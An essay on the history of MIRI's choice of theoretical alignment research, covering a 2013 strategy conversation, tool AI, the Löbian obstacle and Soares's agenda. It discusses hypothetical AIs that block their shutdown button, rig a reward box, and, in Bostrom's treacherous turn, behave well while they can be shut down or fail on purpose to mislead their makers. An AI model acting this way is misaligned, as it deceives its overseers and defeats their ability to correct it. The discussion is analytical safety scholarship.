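Ngo charges that alignment researchers pushed the world in the wrong direction. One reader asked how the balance between capabilities and alignment would look if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance, in which case perhaps no available strategy would have done much better. Ngo replied to the first that he was mainly giving an example of leaders who achieved the opposite of what they intended. His point is that such people should not have great power, and he also writes that he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

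Even that judgment depends on how much difference they made. Ngo rejects the usual excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway, because that person would most likely have been another alignment researcher with the same excuse. He says DeepMind made no real push for large language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. But Ngo also rejects Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced such models, because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. His account therefore implies that alignment researchers brought language models forward by some unknown number of years. Christiano claimed only modest credit for human feedback because he had merely sped it up, but Ngo's objection is that alignment researchers sped things up.

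A reader who shared Ngo's regret said that a later start would have left more time for deep thinking, some of it about agent foundations. The value of those extra years depends on whether the theory would have helped with the AI that companies eventually built. Ngo believes it still can, but the contributor who helped invent some of it does not expect it to.

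## A recorded strategy conversation from October 2013

The fullest record of how MIRI defended its strategy at the time is the transcript of a conversation on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, spoke for the institute. Their guests were three skeptics: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later worked on language models at OpenAI. Karnofsky began by admitting that the three of them often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was.

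MIRI (2014) transcribed much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased it, partly to protect people's privacy. The 62-page document is good evidence that someone made a particular argument in 2013, but weaker evidence of anyone's exact words, and a topic's absence from it proves little. The guests also chose most of the questions, and none asked why MIRI was not training neural networks. MIRI had turned to technical research before October, so Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were partly defending a choice they had made months earlier. MIRI published other conversations with Karnofsky, including *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), so this one is part of a longer argument.

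### Karnofsky's criticism and "tool AI"

The argument had started at least two years before. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call that Amodei also joined. Karnofsky told Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, that its work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the Internet. Tallinn replied that the danger was more like a terminal illness, and that doing nothing would be worse even if it was too early to develop a cure.

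In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. He imagined that its researchers had designed a Friendly AI and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback and this one would involve "no experimentation to test the theory first". He also thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant to real AI.

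His best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. In his account, both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and tricking anybody would serve no purpose. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could work this way and that general AI probably would too. People could use such a tool to study safety and to test a utility function before giving it to an agent.

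Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a safe planning tool would require mostly the same knowledge as a safe agent, because the English phrase "show the user a plan" hides hard problems. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system announces that death is certain because it predicts that the patient will respond with suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. The system only makes a suggestion, but it chooses that suggestion for its effect on the patient.

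Karnofsky also complained that the institute published little and seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or theory. Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. Within a year the institute was concentrating on publishable mathematics. Criticism like Karnofsky's may have encouraged the change, but Muehlhauser did not mention it when he listed his reasons in October 2013.

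### Safety from the ground up

Yudkowsky told the meeting that he had never had much hope of going to an AI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, with results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind throughout. He did not insist that they work "in MIRI's basement", but he knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly one.

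Muehlhauser compared the task to writing autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees choose a different architecture from engineers who only want something that works. He said the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but that someone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different. This is strong evidence for the ground-up explanation, and it does not depend on low expectations of machine learning, since Muehlhauser thought MIRI should work on something else even though he expected the kluge to be the easiest way to build general AI.

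Yudkowsky also did not object to neural networks as components. Amodei asked him to imagine that Google had used opaque statistical methods to build a vision system as good as the human visual cortex, perhaps in 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put such a system into a Friendly AI, as long as people understood its learning algorithm and the system only supplied information. He was nervous about parts that choose actions, especially changes to the AI's own code. He thought a designer who began with a safe architecture would find many places in it where any method would do, but that someone who started from a conglomeration of methods probably couldn't add a safe architecture on top, though they might be able to salvage the pieces.

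Yudkowsky had given a reason for this in January 2013, in a comment on a post by Kaj Sotala and a co-author, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*. They argued that a team using messy methods would reach general AI before anyone working from pure theory, so the institute should also look for imperfect safety measures that suited messy systems. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, or 16% to 10% overall. Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion for any AI that repeatedly rewrites itself. If each rewrite has an independent probability p of corrupting the AI's goals, the probability of at least one corruption in n rewrites is

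1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, the cumulative risk is about 63% after a million rewrites and nearly 100% after a billion. A proof doesn't accumulate risk this way, because if its axioms are true, everything that follows from them is too. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like proof for self-modification, which happens in the predictable environment of a computer chip, but not for the outside world.

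The calculation is sound, but it matters only if AI develops by rewriting itself many times without correction. Steinhardt doubted that designers had to build safety in from the beginning. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but would require persuading AI developers to do it.

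### The smiling faces

Steinhardt had more faith than Yudkowsky in statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel are all sound, the next one from the same barrel probably is too. But he didn't think a superintelligent system would come from the same barrel as the weaker system people had tested.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy in all of its first 10,000 trials. Its actual goal is to produce smiles, and at first it can do that only by making people happy. Later it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, so it covers everything with them and makes nobody happy. He called this a context change. The AI's goal stays the same, and it understands the difference between a smile and happiness. The programmers misunderstood what it was doing, and more trials of the same kind would not have corrected them.

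Amodei and Steinhardt found such an AI implausible. They argued that it would already need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and that because the world changes constantly, a system that relied on surface regularities would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that this was true of beliefs but not of values. If an AI believes that things fall upward, "reality bites back", but if a tenth of its utility function is wrong, nothing in the other nine-tenths will reveal the error.

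That is a good answer to the claim that a capable AI could not have a foolish goal, but it doesn't show that training would give an AI such a goal. Steinhardt thought that people would have a strong incentive to solve the problem of specifying goals even before AI became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. Steinhardt then gave a partial example, systems that inferred a driver's goals from their driving, though he did not claim that they came close to solving the general problem. Within four years, researchers had published the experiments in which Atari-playing programs and simulated robots learned from human preferences. Those experiments were work on Yudkowsky's problem, although they did not solve it.

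### Soups and maximizers

Karnofsky said that everyone seemed to be discussing an AI that people would give a utility function and switch on. Steinhardt agreed, and later said that it might matter whether AI was a utility maximizer or something else. Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI would look like a utility maximizer. He said a paperclip maximizer might at first resemble "a big soup of heuristics" and only later rebuild itself around beliefs and a rough utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed.

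The maximizer was thus the intended design for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky confirmed this in the summary published with the transcript. He felt that Steinhardt's draft misrepresented him, and wrote in his own version that a Friendly AI would need a transparent utility function. For other AI, the maximizer was a forecast about the end of development, so a messy early system would not count against it. This supports both Turner's view that early writers expected maximizers and the defenders' reply that nobody expected the first systems to look like one.

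The best evidence that this forecast led Yudkowsky to favour theory is what he said about tool AI. He expected people to build general AI with the help of AI, and didn't see how a system without goals could help to design itself. He said a question-answering system with no goals was possible, but would take about 50 years longer than Friendly AI. Karnofsky's plan for experiments required a safe tool first. Because Yudkowsky thought powerful systems would pursue goals, he did not think such a tool would exist in time.

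But pursuing goals is not quite the same as maximizing a fixed function. When Steinhardt called classical decision theory a bad framework for AI, Yudkowsky said that the agent did not have to be an expected utility maximizer and asked for another general formalism. Steinhardt didn't offer one. The maximizer was partly a prediction, but also the only precise model of a goal-directed agent in the discussion.

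### "They lost, right?"

Yudkowsky's worst misjudgment of machine learning came during a discussion of transparency, or how well people can understand why a system does what it does. He said that AI researchers had always put performance before understanding, and recalled a time when people admired neural networks because nobody understood them. When Steinhardt said that neural networks were still around, Yudkowsky asked, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

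Yudkowsky then brought up deep belief networks, a type of layered network that had helped revive the field. Steinhardt called them "new branding" for neural networks. Yudkowsky thought they were importantly different, because they had a theoretical justification and researchers could look at the intermediate nodes to see what categories a network was forming. He believed the mystique of gradient descent had faded and that people now preferred systems with transparent internals.

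So he knew that a kind of neural network was doing well, but he thought the opaque kind had lost to a more principled one. This was also wrong, since the networks behind the 2012 breakthrough learned by gradient descent and were very hard to interpret. But Steinhardt, who knew the field much better, agreed with him that researchers had come to prefer theory and transparency.

In the rest of the conversation, the speakers express more uncertainty about methods than confidence that neural networks would fail. Yudkowsky asked whether Amodei's imaginary vision system worked like a brain. Most of the cortex might be doing roughly the same thing, so a system that copied it might generalize to many other tasks. Muehlhauser's kluge included machine learning, and neither man seems to have ruled it out.

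Uncertainty about methods led people to theory only if they also thought it was dangerous to wait. The critics were uncertain too, but drew the opposite conclusion. In the 2011 call, Amodei said that Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is, and that the concept of Friendly AI might not apply to such a system at all. In 2013, a commenter on one of MIRI's papers suggested that there could be ten billion equally plausible models of AI, so research on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted, and preferred to wait until the shape of general AI was clearer.

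### Waiting for an AI to poke

Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but expected better AI to make this orders of magnitude easier. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", rather than the current one of pure theory. He suspected that he considered Friendly AI a harder problem than Yudkowsky did, and gave this as a reason to wait for better tools.

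This is the access argument, but it came from a critic, who used it to argue for postponing the work. Nobody from MIRI said that the institute would run experiments if it had better systems. In the summary, Yudkowsky objected that AI might develop too quickly to leave time for the work and that an AI capable of helping might not be safe. If he believed that, a shortage of good systems cannot have been his main reason for choosing theory.

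Steinhardt didn't think researchers had to wait. When he and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014 (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014, *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy*), he recommended starting with existing systems and moving gradually to more complex ones, though he admitted that the harder problems might be of a different kind. He suggested work on formal descriptions of what people want from a system, more flexible ways of verifying software, and tools for interpreting systems that learn.

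Amodei thought that much of the disagreement came down to how hard transparency would be, and Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was. They could have proposed studying the neural networks of the day to find out, but they again missed the opportunity and argued from the history of AI instead. Yudkowsky defended armchair prediction with a story. For a book chapter by Bostrom, he had invented a neural network that rejected loan applicants with typically Black names even though it was not allowed to consider race, and something very similar then happened.

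### Theory that could help build AI

In the discussion of academics, Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for MIRI and ought to become an academic field like string theory. Muehlhauser said the real disagreement was about how much of the work people could safely do in public, "because you can use FAI knowledge to build AGI and somebody will do that". Yudkowsky estimated that only a tenth of the work on Friendly AI concerned what the AI should value or how it should learn this, and that the rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. He said he would like Karnofsky's plan much better if he could imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build general AI five years earlier.

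People at MIRI therefore did fear speeding up AI in 2013. Amodei remembered hearing Yudkowsky suggest that even efforts to make science more honest might do harm by bringing AI closer, and Yudkowsky conceded only that this was a harder case to make. But in this conversation the fear was about theory, which is a reason to keep results within a small group, as MIRI later did, and not to prefer mathematics to experiments.

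### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's best-known mathematics that year came from its work on tiling, the question of when an AI can trust a successor it builds. In the basic problem, an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The AI can show that the successor will act only when it has a proof of safety. To approve the successor, it also has to show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this. A consistent system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI can't prove in advance everything that a smarter successor will prove, so it can't approve one that uses the same system. It could approve a successor with weaker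 axioms, but then every generation would be weaker than the last. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* compares this weakening to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found partial solutions, which Yudkowsky presented in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* in 2013. None was fit for a real AI. One requires the AI to believe that a standard set of mathematical axioms contains a contradiction.

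Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI thought people would have to solve the problem on the way to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said it might never arise in a real system. MIRI valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it, which was true of almost nothing else in the subject. Steinhardt realized he had heard this several times before and had always taken it to mean the obstacle was small.

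Yudkowsky had given readers much the same reason before the meeting, when he presented the paper, adding that every line of research has to start somewhere. He also compared the work to a theory of perfect chess. A method that needs infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov, but he argued that anyone who cannot describe even that method doesn't understand the problem well enough to build a real chess program. When a commenter objected that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, Yudkowsky said he would be interested to read that paper.

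He turned out to be right that the obstacle might be avoidable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, and the 2025 paper still only sketches the basic results.

The problem was precise enough for outsiders to start work, but it was less useful for recruiting help than Yudkowsky had hoped, because it did not get them to keep asking how an AI would use the result. In January 2014 Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that by far the most progress had come from people who kept asking this, and that people at MIRI's workshops could work all day on closely related puzzles and produce nothing of value to Friendly AI.

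### Talent and academic interest

Muehlhauser's reasons for the change in 2013 were more varied than Yudkowsky's. He expected technical research to attract stronger thinkers and more academic interest, and to answer some strategic questions that nobody could answer from "a philosopher's chair", such as how many of the possible AIs that narrowly miss being Friendly would be worse than a paperclip maximizer. MIRI was also freer to do technical work because other organizations had taken over much of its community building, strategy research and rationality training.

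The guests questioned the first two reasons. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and Karnofsky suspected MIRI of pursuing whichever academics would pay attention to it when it should have been talking to people who worked on AI. If academic interest had been decisive, research on machine learning would have been at least as good a choice.

Muehlhauser was not sure MIRI had chosen the best technical problems either. In January he said that program synthesis, or automatic programming, might be even more likely to help than "the decision theory stuff". He imagined a future AI that used whatever worked for vision and movement but made its main decisions in a small core of verified code. He also thought a more conventional account of AI safety would appeal to more researchers but might not lead them to the problems Yudkowsky considered useful. Muehlhauser's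 reasons therefore explain why MIRI wanted technical research, but Yudkowsky's judgment seems to explain much of the choice of problems.

### The shutdown button

The last part of the October transcript is about MIRI's research agenda. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn a person's utility function than in the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky said he had a file of problems like that, but none he could state as crisply as the Löbian obstacle. He thought he had to solve at least half of a problem before he could hand it to anyone else. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics know how to formalize things.

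They tested this on an example. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that can modify itself but always keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that regularly checks an input and stops if the input is a one, which would work for any algorithm. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it was a fact about the machine, not about the mind running on it. An AI that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks has a reason to build itself a new machine without the button, because the stack will be lower if somebody shuts it down. Steinhardt then suggested an AI that maximizes its utility on condition that it always obeys the shutdown signal. Yudkowsky answered, and Steinhardt agreed, that such an AI would put its hand in front of the button to stop anyone from sending the signal.

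Here the picture of AI as a goal-directed agent clearly shaped the research. It determined what counted as a problem and ruled out an answer that an ordinary software engineer might have accepted. Steinhardt said that talk of rational agents relied on strong assumptions about AI that he did not share, and Yudkowsky replied that these assumptions were very mainstream.

Steinhardt still thought this was the wrong problem to work on first. He would look at why it was so difficult, pick an underlying difficulty with few prerequisites, and try to solve that. Yudkowsky said he had arrived at the shutdown button this way, starting from the problem of building a Friendly AI. Steinhardt agreed that the method was the same, but he wanted to start from existing systems.

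## Published reasons for research that does not depend on how AI is built

MIRI argued in print that researchers should look for problems that would arise in almost any advanced AI, however it was built, whereas Steinhardt wanted them to start from existing systems. MIRI's argument belongs under the paradigm explanation, which has two versions. In the predictive version, researchers expected that deep learning would not lead to general AI. In the agnostic version, they did not know whether it would, and chose work that would be useful either way.

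MIRI's stated reasons for turning to mathematics in 2013 fit neither version. In a strategy statement that April (MIRI, 2013), Muehlhauser explained that good strategy research was hard to buy because few people could do it and most existing thinking was unwritten. He added that MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side, and that a mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without first accepting MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each. Muehlhauser compared mathematics with outreach, strategy and philosophy, but not with machine learning, and made no forecast about AI methods.

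MIRI published its fuller argument 20 months later, so it is weak evidence of what motivated anyone in early 2013. But Yudkowsky was already using part of it in 2013, when he compared his work on tiling to a theory of perfect chess.

### The test of unlimited computing power

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares wrote that MIRI found its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had enormous computing power and the AI's goal was very simple. MIRI then kept the problems that were tractable, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Soares called a problem tractable if people could do productive mathematical research on it, so these criteria already include MIRI's preference for mathematics and can't explain it.

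Chess was the main illustration. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine, which did have a person hidden inside, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that a machine could not play chess because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and no move in chess does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every possible continuation to the end of the game, mark the final positions as wins, draws or losses, and work backwards, assuming each player always chooses the best move available. No computer can finish this calculation, but practical chess programs approximate it. Soares thought research on aligned AI was still at the stage computer chess had been at before Shannon.

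He wrote that in other areas of AI, such as vision and language, researchers already knew how to solve problems in principle, and that deep learning was "a very powerful and exciting tool" for solving them in practice. He considered that work important for making AI more capable but less urgent for making it safe. Someone who believed this could watch deep learning succeed for years without seeing any reason to change research programs.

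### A program that makes diamonds

Soares's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories and laboratories. Its only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. He asks how anyone would program it.

It helps to start with a task that people do know how to program. An indestructible box shows the computer pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer can use a limited version of AIXI, with programs as its hypotheses about the box and more weight on the simpler ones. After discarding those that conflict with what it has seen, it picks the answer a with the highest value of

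sum over remaining programs h of weight(h) × the score that h predicts for a

The computer never has to analyze how any h works, because h's predictions include the score. The box has to be indestructible; otherwise, the best plan would probably be to open it and rig the scoring.

To make diamonds, the computer would have to replace the predicted score with the amount of diamond in the world that h describes. Nobody knew how to write a function that measures this amount, because h is a string of code that predicts camera images and other readings, and no part of it is labeled "carbon". Two programs might predict the same image even though one represents a diamond in front of the camera and the other represents a photograph of a diamond. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call this problem ontology identification in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first technical agenda.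 The problem becomes harder as the computer learns. The computer may first model the world as atoms, then as protons, neutrons and electrons, and then as quantum fields, and it has to recognize diamond at every stage.

The agenda describes two further gaps. The computer is outside the box, but it is part of the universe it is supposed to fill with diamonds, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Nobody had worked out which worlds those are or how to rank them by simplicity.

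The computer also has to compare actions, although it is a deterministic program that will take only one of them. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The standard method holds the copy's move fixed, varies the computer's own move and recommends betrayal. But the two programs will make the same move, so both would do better if they cooperated. A special rule for exact copies would not be enough, because the computer might also play against a program that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

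Programmers could avoid locating diamonds by telling the machine to maximize presses of a reward button, which a supervisor would press whenever the work seemed to be going well. Soares replied that a signal controlled by a supervisor much less intelligent than the machine would not always be enough to define correct behavior.

### The premises

The published case amounts to four premises:

1. An AI that nobody understands is dangerous, and tests alone cannot show that it is safe.
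2. If nobody can say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody understands the problem.
3. A solution in principle gives people concepts that help with any real design.
4. Theorists can find such solutions before advanced AI exists, and others may not find them in time.

Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment to show the limits of testing. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A test on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves. This is good evidence that tests can miss what their designers leave out. But it comes from an experiment on a simple existing system, so it also shows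 that safety researchers can learn from such experiments.

*Unbounded analysis*, an explanation of the method, defends the second premise by arguing that people who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with limited computing power either. This is true of programs, since one that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one, but people can have a working program without understanding it. In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, an online discussion of the 2014 document, Soares agreed that people could probably reach general AI by adding parts until it worked, roughly as evolution did, but he thought an AI built this way was much more likely to be unfriendly. Because his claim was about safety, the success of language models that nobody fully understands does not refute it.

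Assuming unlimited computing power may also create problems. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell, who expected general AI to resemble the brain, argued that the assumption tempts people to extrapolate a whole universe into the far future and then look for a way to value the result, whereas children start with a small model of the world and their values grow along with it. Soares replied that one can always leave spare computing power unused. Another commenter answered that the assumption could still draw attention to the wrong questions. An AI with unlimited computing power can replace all its models with a single true one and then has to find the carbon in it, while a limited AI would keep several models and translate between them. The commenter expected AI developers to solve that translation problem anyway, with experimental machine learning, in which case MIRI did not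 need to work on it.

The evidence for the last premise is historical. Soares cited Alan Turing on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess. Critics replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer about a century before Turing's theory, and that Konrad Zuse later built a working one for practical purposes. Each side picked examples that suited it, and a list of successful theories doesn't show how many others failed. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a revised version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept that their work might turn out to be irrelevant but think making no preparations would be riskier. They had originally written that such theory would make it "drastically easier" to design aligned systems, but changed this to "markedly easier" in the revision.

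Both versions also admit that the theory might help people build intelligent systems in general. Soares even cited this kind of influence in favor of theory. He noted that DeepMind's founders had counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which drew on Hutter's work, as one of four signs that it was time to start on general AI. Someone who chose theory mainly for fear of speeding up AI would be unlikely to highlight that example.

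### Can a result that fits every design constrain any of them?

The third premise is the most doubtful, because a result that holds for every possible AI may be too general to help an engineer decide what to change in a particular one.

Soares's best answer was the history of expert systems, programs that reasoned from collections of handwritten rules. Their designers could have said that the world is too messy for exact solutions and that ad hoc rules were the best anyone could do. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent probabilities and their dependencies in graphs, which, according to Soares, made a whole class of ad hoc methods obsolete. He thought AI still lacked several tools of this kind. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods, though sound and useful, had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing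 them nearly everywhere else.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, suggests another answer. It takes place in a world where people have airplanes and rockets but have not discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Beth, a researcher, studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso expects future engineers to aim at the Moon, add steering fins and correct the course as they go. Beth replies that proving a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum would not guarantee a real landing, but that engineers could then add steering jets and might get there. She says the aim is to get past "an approximately 0% chance of success", not to raise the odds from 99% to 100%.

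This is a good answer for rockets, because gravity acts on every rocket, whatever its fuel, and rules out nearly every course Alfonso might try. But readers find the analogy persuasive partly because they know that Newton's laws exist, and critics doubted that intelligence has equivalent laws. One commenter on the 2014 agenda compared the search for a general theory of intelligence to the search for El Dorado, because the only known general intelligence, the human brain, looks like a collection of learned heuristics. Soares replied that birds were once the only known flying things, but that once people understood the physics, they built planes that were simpler than birds, flew faster and carried more.

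Beth also claims that a proposal that only feels as if it might work has roughly no chance of working. Alfonso asks whether uncertainty automatically means failure, and she more or less says that it does. This would be false of making AI capable, since many advances in deep learning came from hacks that nobody could justify beforehand. The dialogue contains no independent evidence that safety is different.

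*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay built on the same analogy, addresses the common question of what would go wrong without the theory. One of MIRI's topics was logical uncertainty, or how to reason about mathematical claims that one has not had time to prove or disprove. MIRI answered that its researchers were not picturing a specific AI that would fail catastrophically without a theory of logical uncertainty. That answer is consistent with not knowing how AI will work, but it gave critics no prediction to check.

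The research still relied on some assumptions about AI. Soares wrote that an AI would have a hard time steering the future unless it did something like modeling the world, predicting outcomes and ranking them. He left the method open but assumed that the systems worth worrying about would pursue goals. Even if that is right, nobody writes a trained network's ranking function by hand, so the problem of specifying diamond becomes one of finding out what the network has learned to rank highly. Researchers need access to the network to do that.

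### Deep learning on MIRI's forum

In March 2015 MIRI opened a website for discussing its research problems (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). According to *New forum for MIRI research*, general advances in AI and machine learning were off-topic unless someone applied them directly to a more relevant area. The same rule excluded general mathematical logic, futurism and effective altruism, so it does not by itself show hostility to deep learning.

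A critic objected that safety research and AI research could not be separate. The critic wrote that a recommendation system somewhere in Google or Facebook was showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that learning to make such a system respect its creators' values would help people now and teach researchers something about the larger problem. A researcher who worked for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI replied that a small-scale demonstration of this kind would be on topic, as would a post arguing that deep learning could or could not learn human values, but a report on how well deep learning did at standard tasks would not be.

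The researcher also explained how theory might apply to real systems. One could first design a Friendly AI around an ideal method of prediction that needs unlimited computing power, and then ask whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. Programmers do something similar when they use a component without knowing how it works inside, as long as it meets its specification. This answer to the worry about generality is more practical than the rocket analogy because it describes what an engineer would do with the result. But it works only if the specification covers everything that matters for safety. The researcher conceded that people would sometimes have to judge an algorithm by its past performance, which might not be a reliable guide in new situations.

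The critic expected general AI in 10 to 15 years and thought a theory-first approach would be useless until it was nearly complete. The researcher considered that timeline fairly unlikely but agreed that partial solutions might be worth having by then, and admitted not knowing a good way to produce them.

### What MIRI expected of neural networks

The published texts mostly support the agnostic version. Soares wrote in *MIRI's Approach*, "We do not further discriminate between different types of AI software systems," and claimed that the results would be useful whatever architecture the first intelligent machines had. He did assume that people would write new software instead of copying a human brain. He also expected any highly reliable system to need some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency", an expectation that belongs to the ground-up explanation.

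Soares was less neutral in discussion. After the agenda came out in December 2014, a reader asked why MIRI was not working with existing projects to build general AI. Soares answered in *MIRI's technical research agenda* that the solution would take more than a bigger database of common sense or "deeper neural networks". He did not think current systems were close enough to general AI for practical safety work on them to have a high chance of mattering later. His prediction was milder than Yudkowsky's remark the year before that neural networks had lost, because Soares expected them to be insufficient by themselves, which means they could still be part of the solution.

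He made a bolder forecast in 2015, in his exchange with Cannell. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how a general AI builds its picture of the world, and strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain it. He mentioned the alternative that the programmer would not know either, because "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The developers of today's language models would have to give an answer close to the second.

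People outside MIRI also had low expectations. In the same comments, someone defending the theoretical foundations of machine learning wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody sincerely believed that superintelligent AI made of deep neural networks was imminent. In 2025, a reader called this "deeply ironic".

Soares also gave some support to the access explanation. He agreed with a commenter on the agenda that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. But he wrote that no prototype of a general AI existed, and that it seemed imprudent to neglect safety until one did. He saw the lack of a suitable system as a reason to begin with theory, whereas Karnofsky had treated it as a reason to wait.

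In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning. A reply in *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes this agenda as planning for a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which little time might be left and general AI would be built with technology not much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

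## The belief that lessons from weaker AI will not carry over

A researcher in 2013 who believed that methods for making a weak AI behave well would fail on one powerful enough to overcome its makers could have seen little point in experimenting on neural networks, even if they were certain that neural networks would lead to general AI. They would have had to get the necessary understanding from something other than experience with existing systems, and theory was the obvious candidate.

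This belief resembles the access explanation but is more pessimistic. Karnofsky wanted to wait for an AI he could experiment on, and assumed that a suitable one would come along. If lessons don't carry over, the first AI that researchers could learn from about what they most need to know is also the first that could kill them. Better models would then never make experiments adequate, which would explain why MIRI turned to policy rather than experiments in response to GPT-4.

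Yudkowsky was already making the argument in October 2013, with his example of an AI that makes people happy until it can make smiling faces directly. The best-known versions date from 2014 and 2022, too late to have influenced MIRI's turn to mathematics.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Bostrom gave the argument its name, the treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones have occasional accidents. Smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude, with good statistics to support them, that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The AI cooperates, and the more intelligent they make it, the better it behaves. When they let it out, it begins to reshape the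 world according to its own values.

An AI whose goals differ from its makers' has a reason to behave well for as long as they can shut it down, so its good behavior could mislead them. Its failures could also mislead them. If it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals, it might malfunction on purpose, in a way that gives them a false insight and leads them to trust the next system more.

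The other way does not involve deceit at first. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

The story establishes that a long record of improving behavior is compatible with goals like these, but not that an AI would have them.

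### What a clean record measures

Suppose an AI passes all 3,000 of its safety tests. If it fails each test independently with the same probability p, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^3000. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

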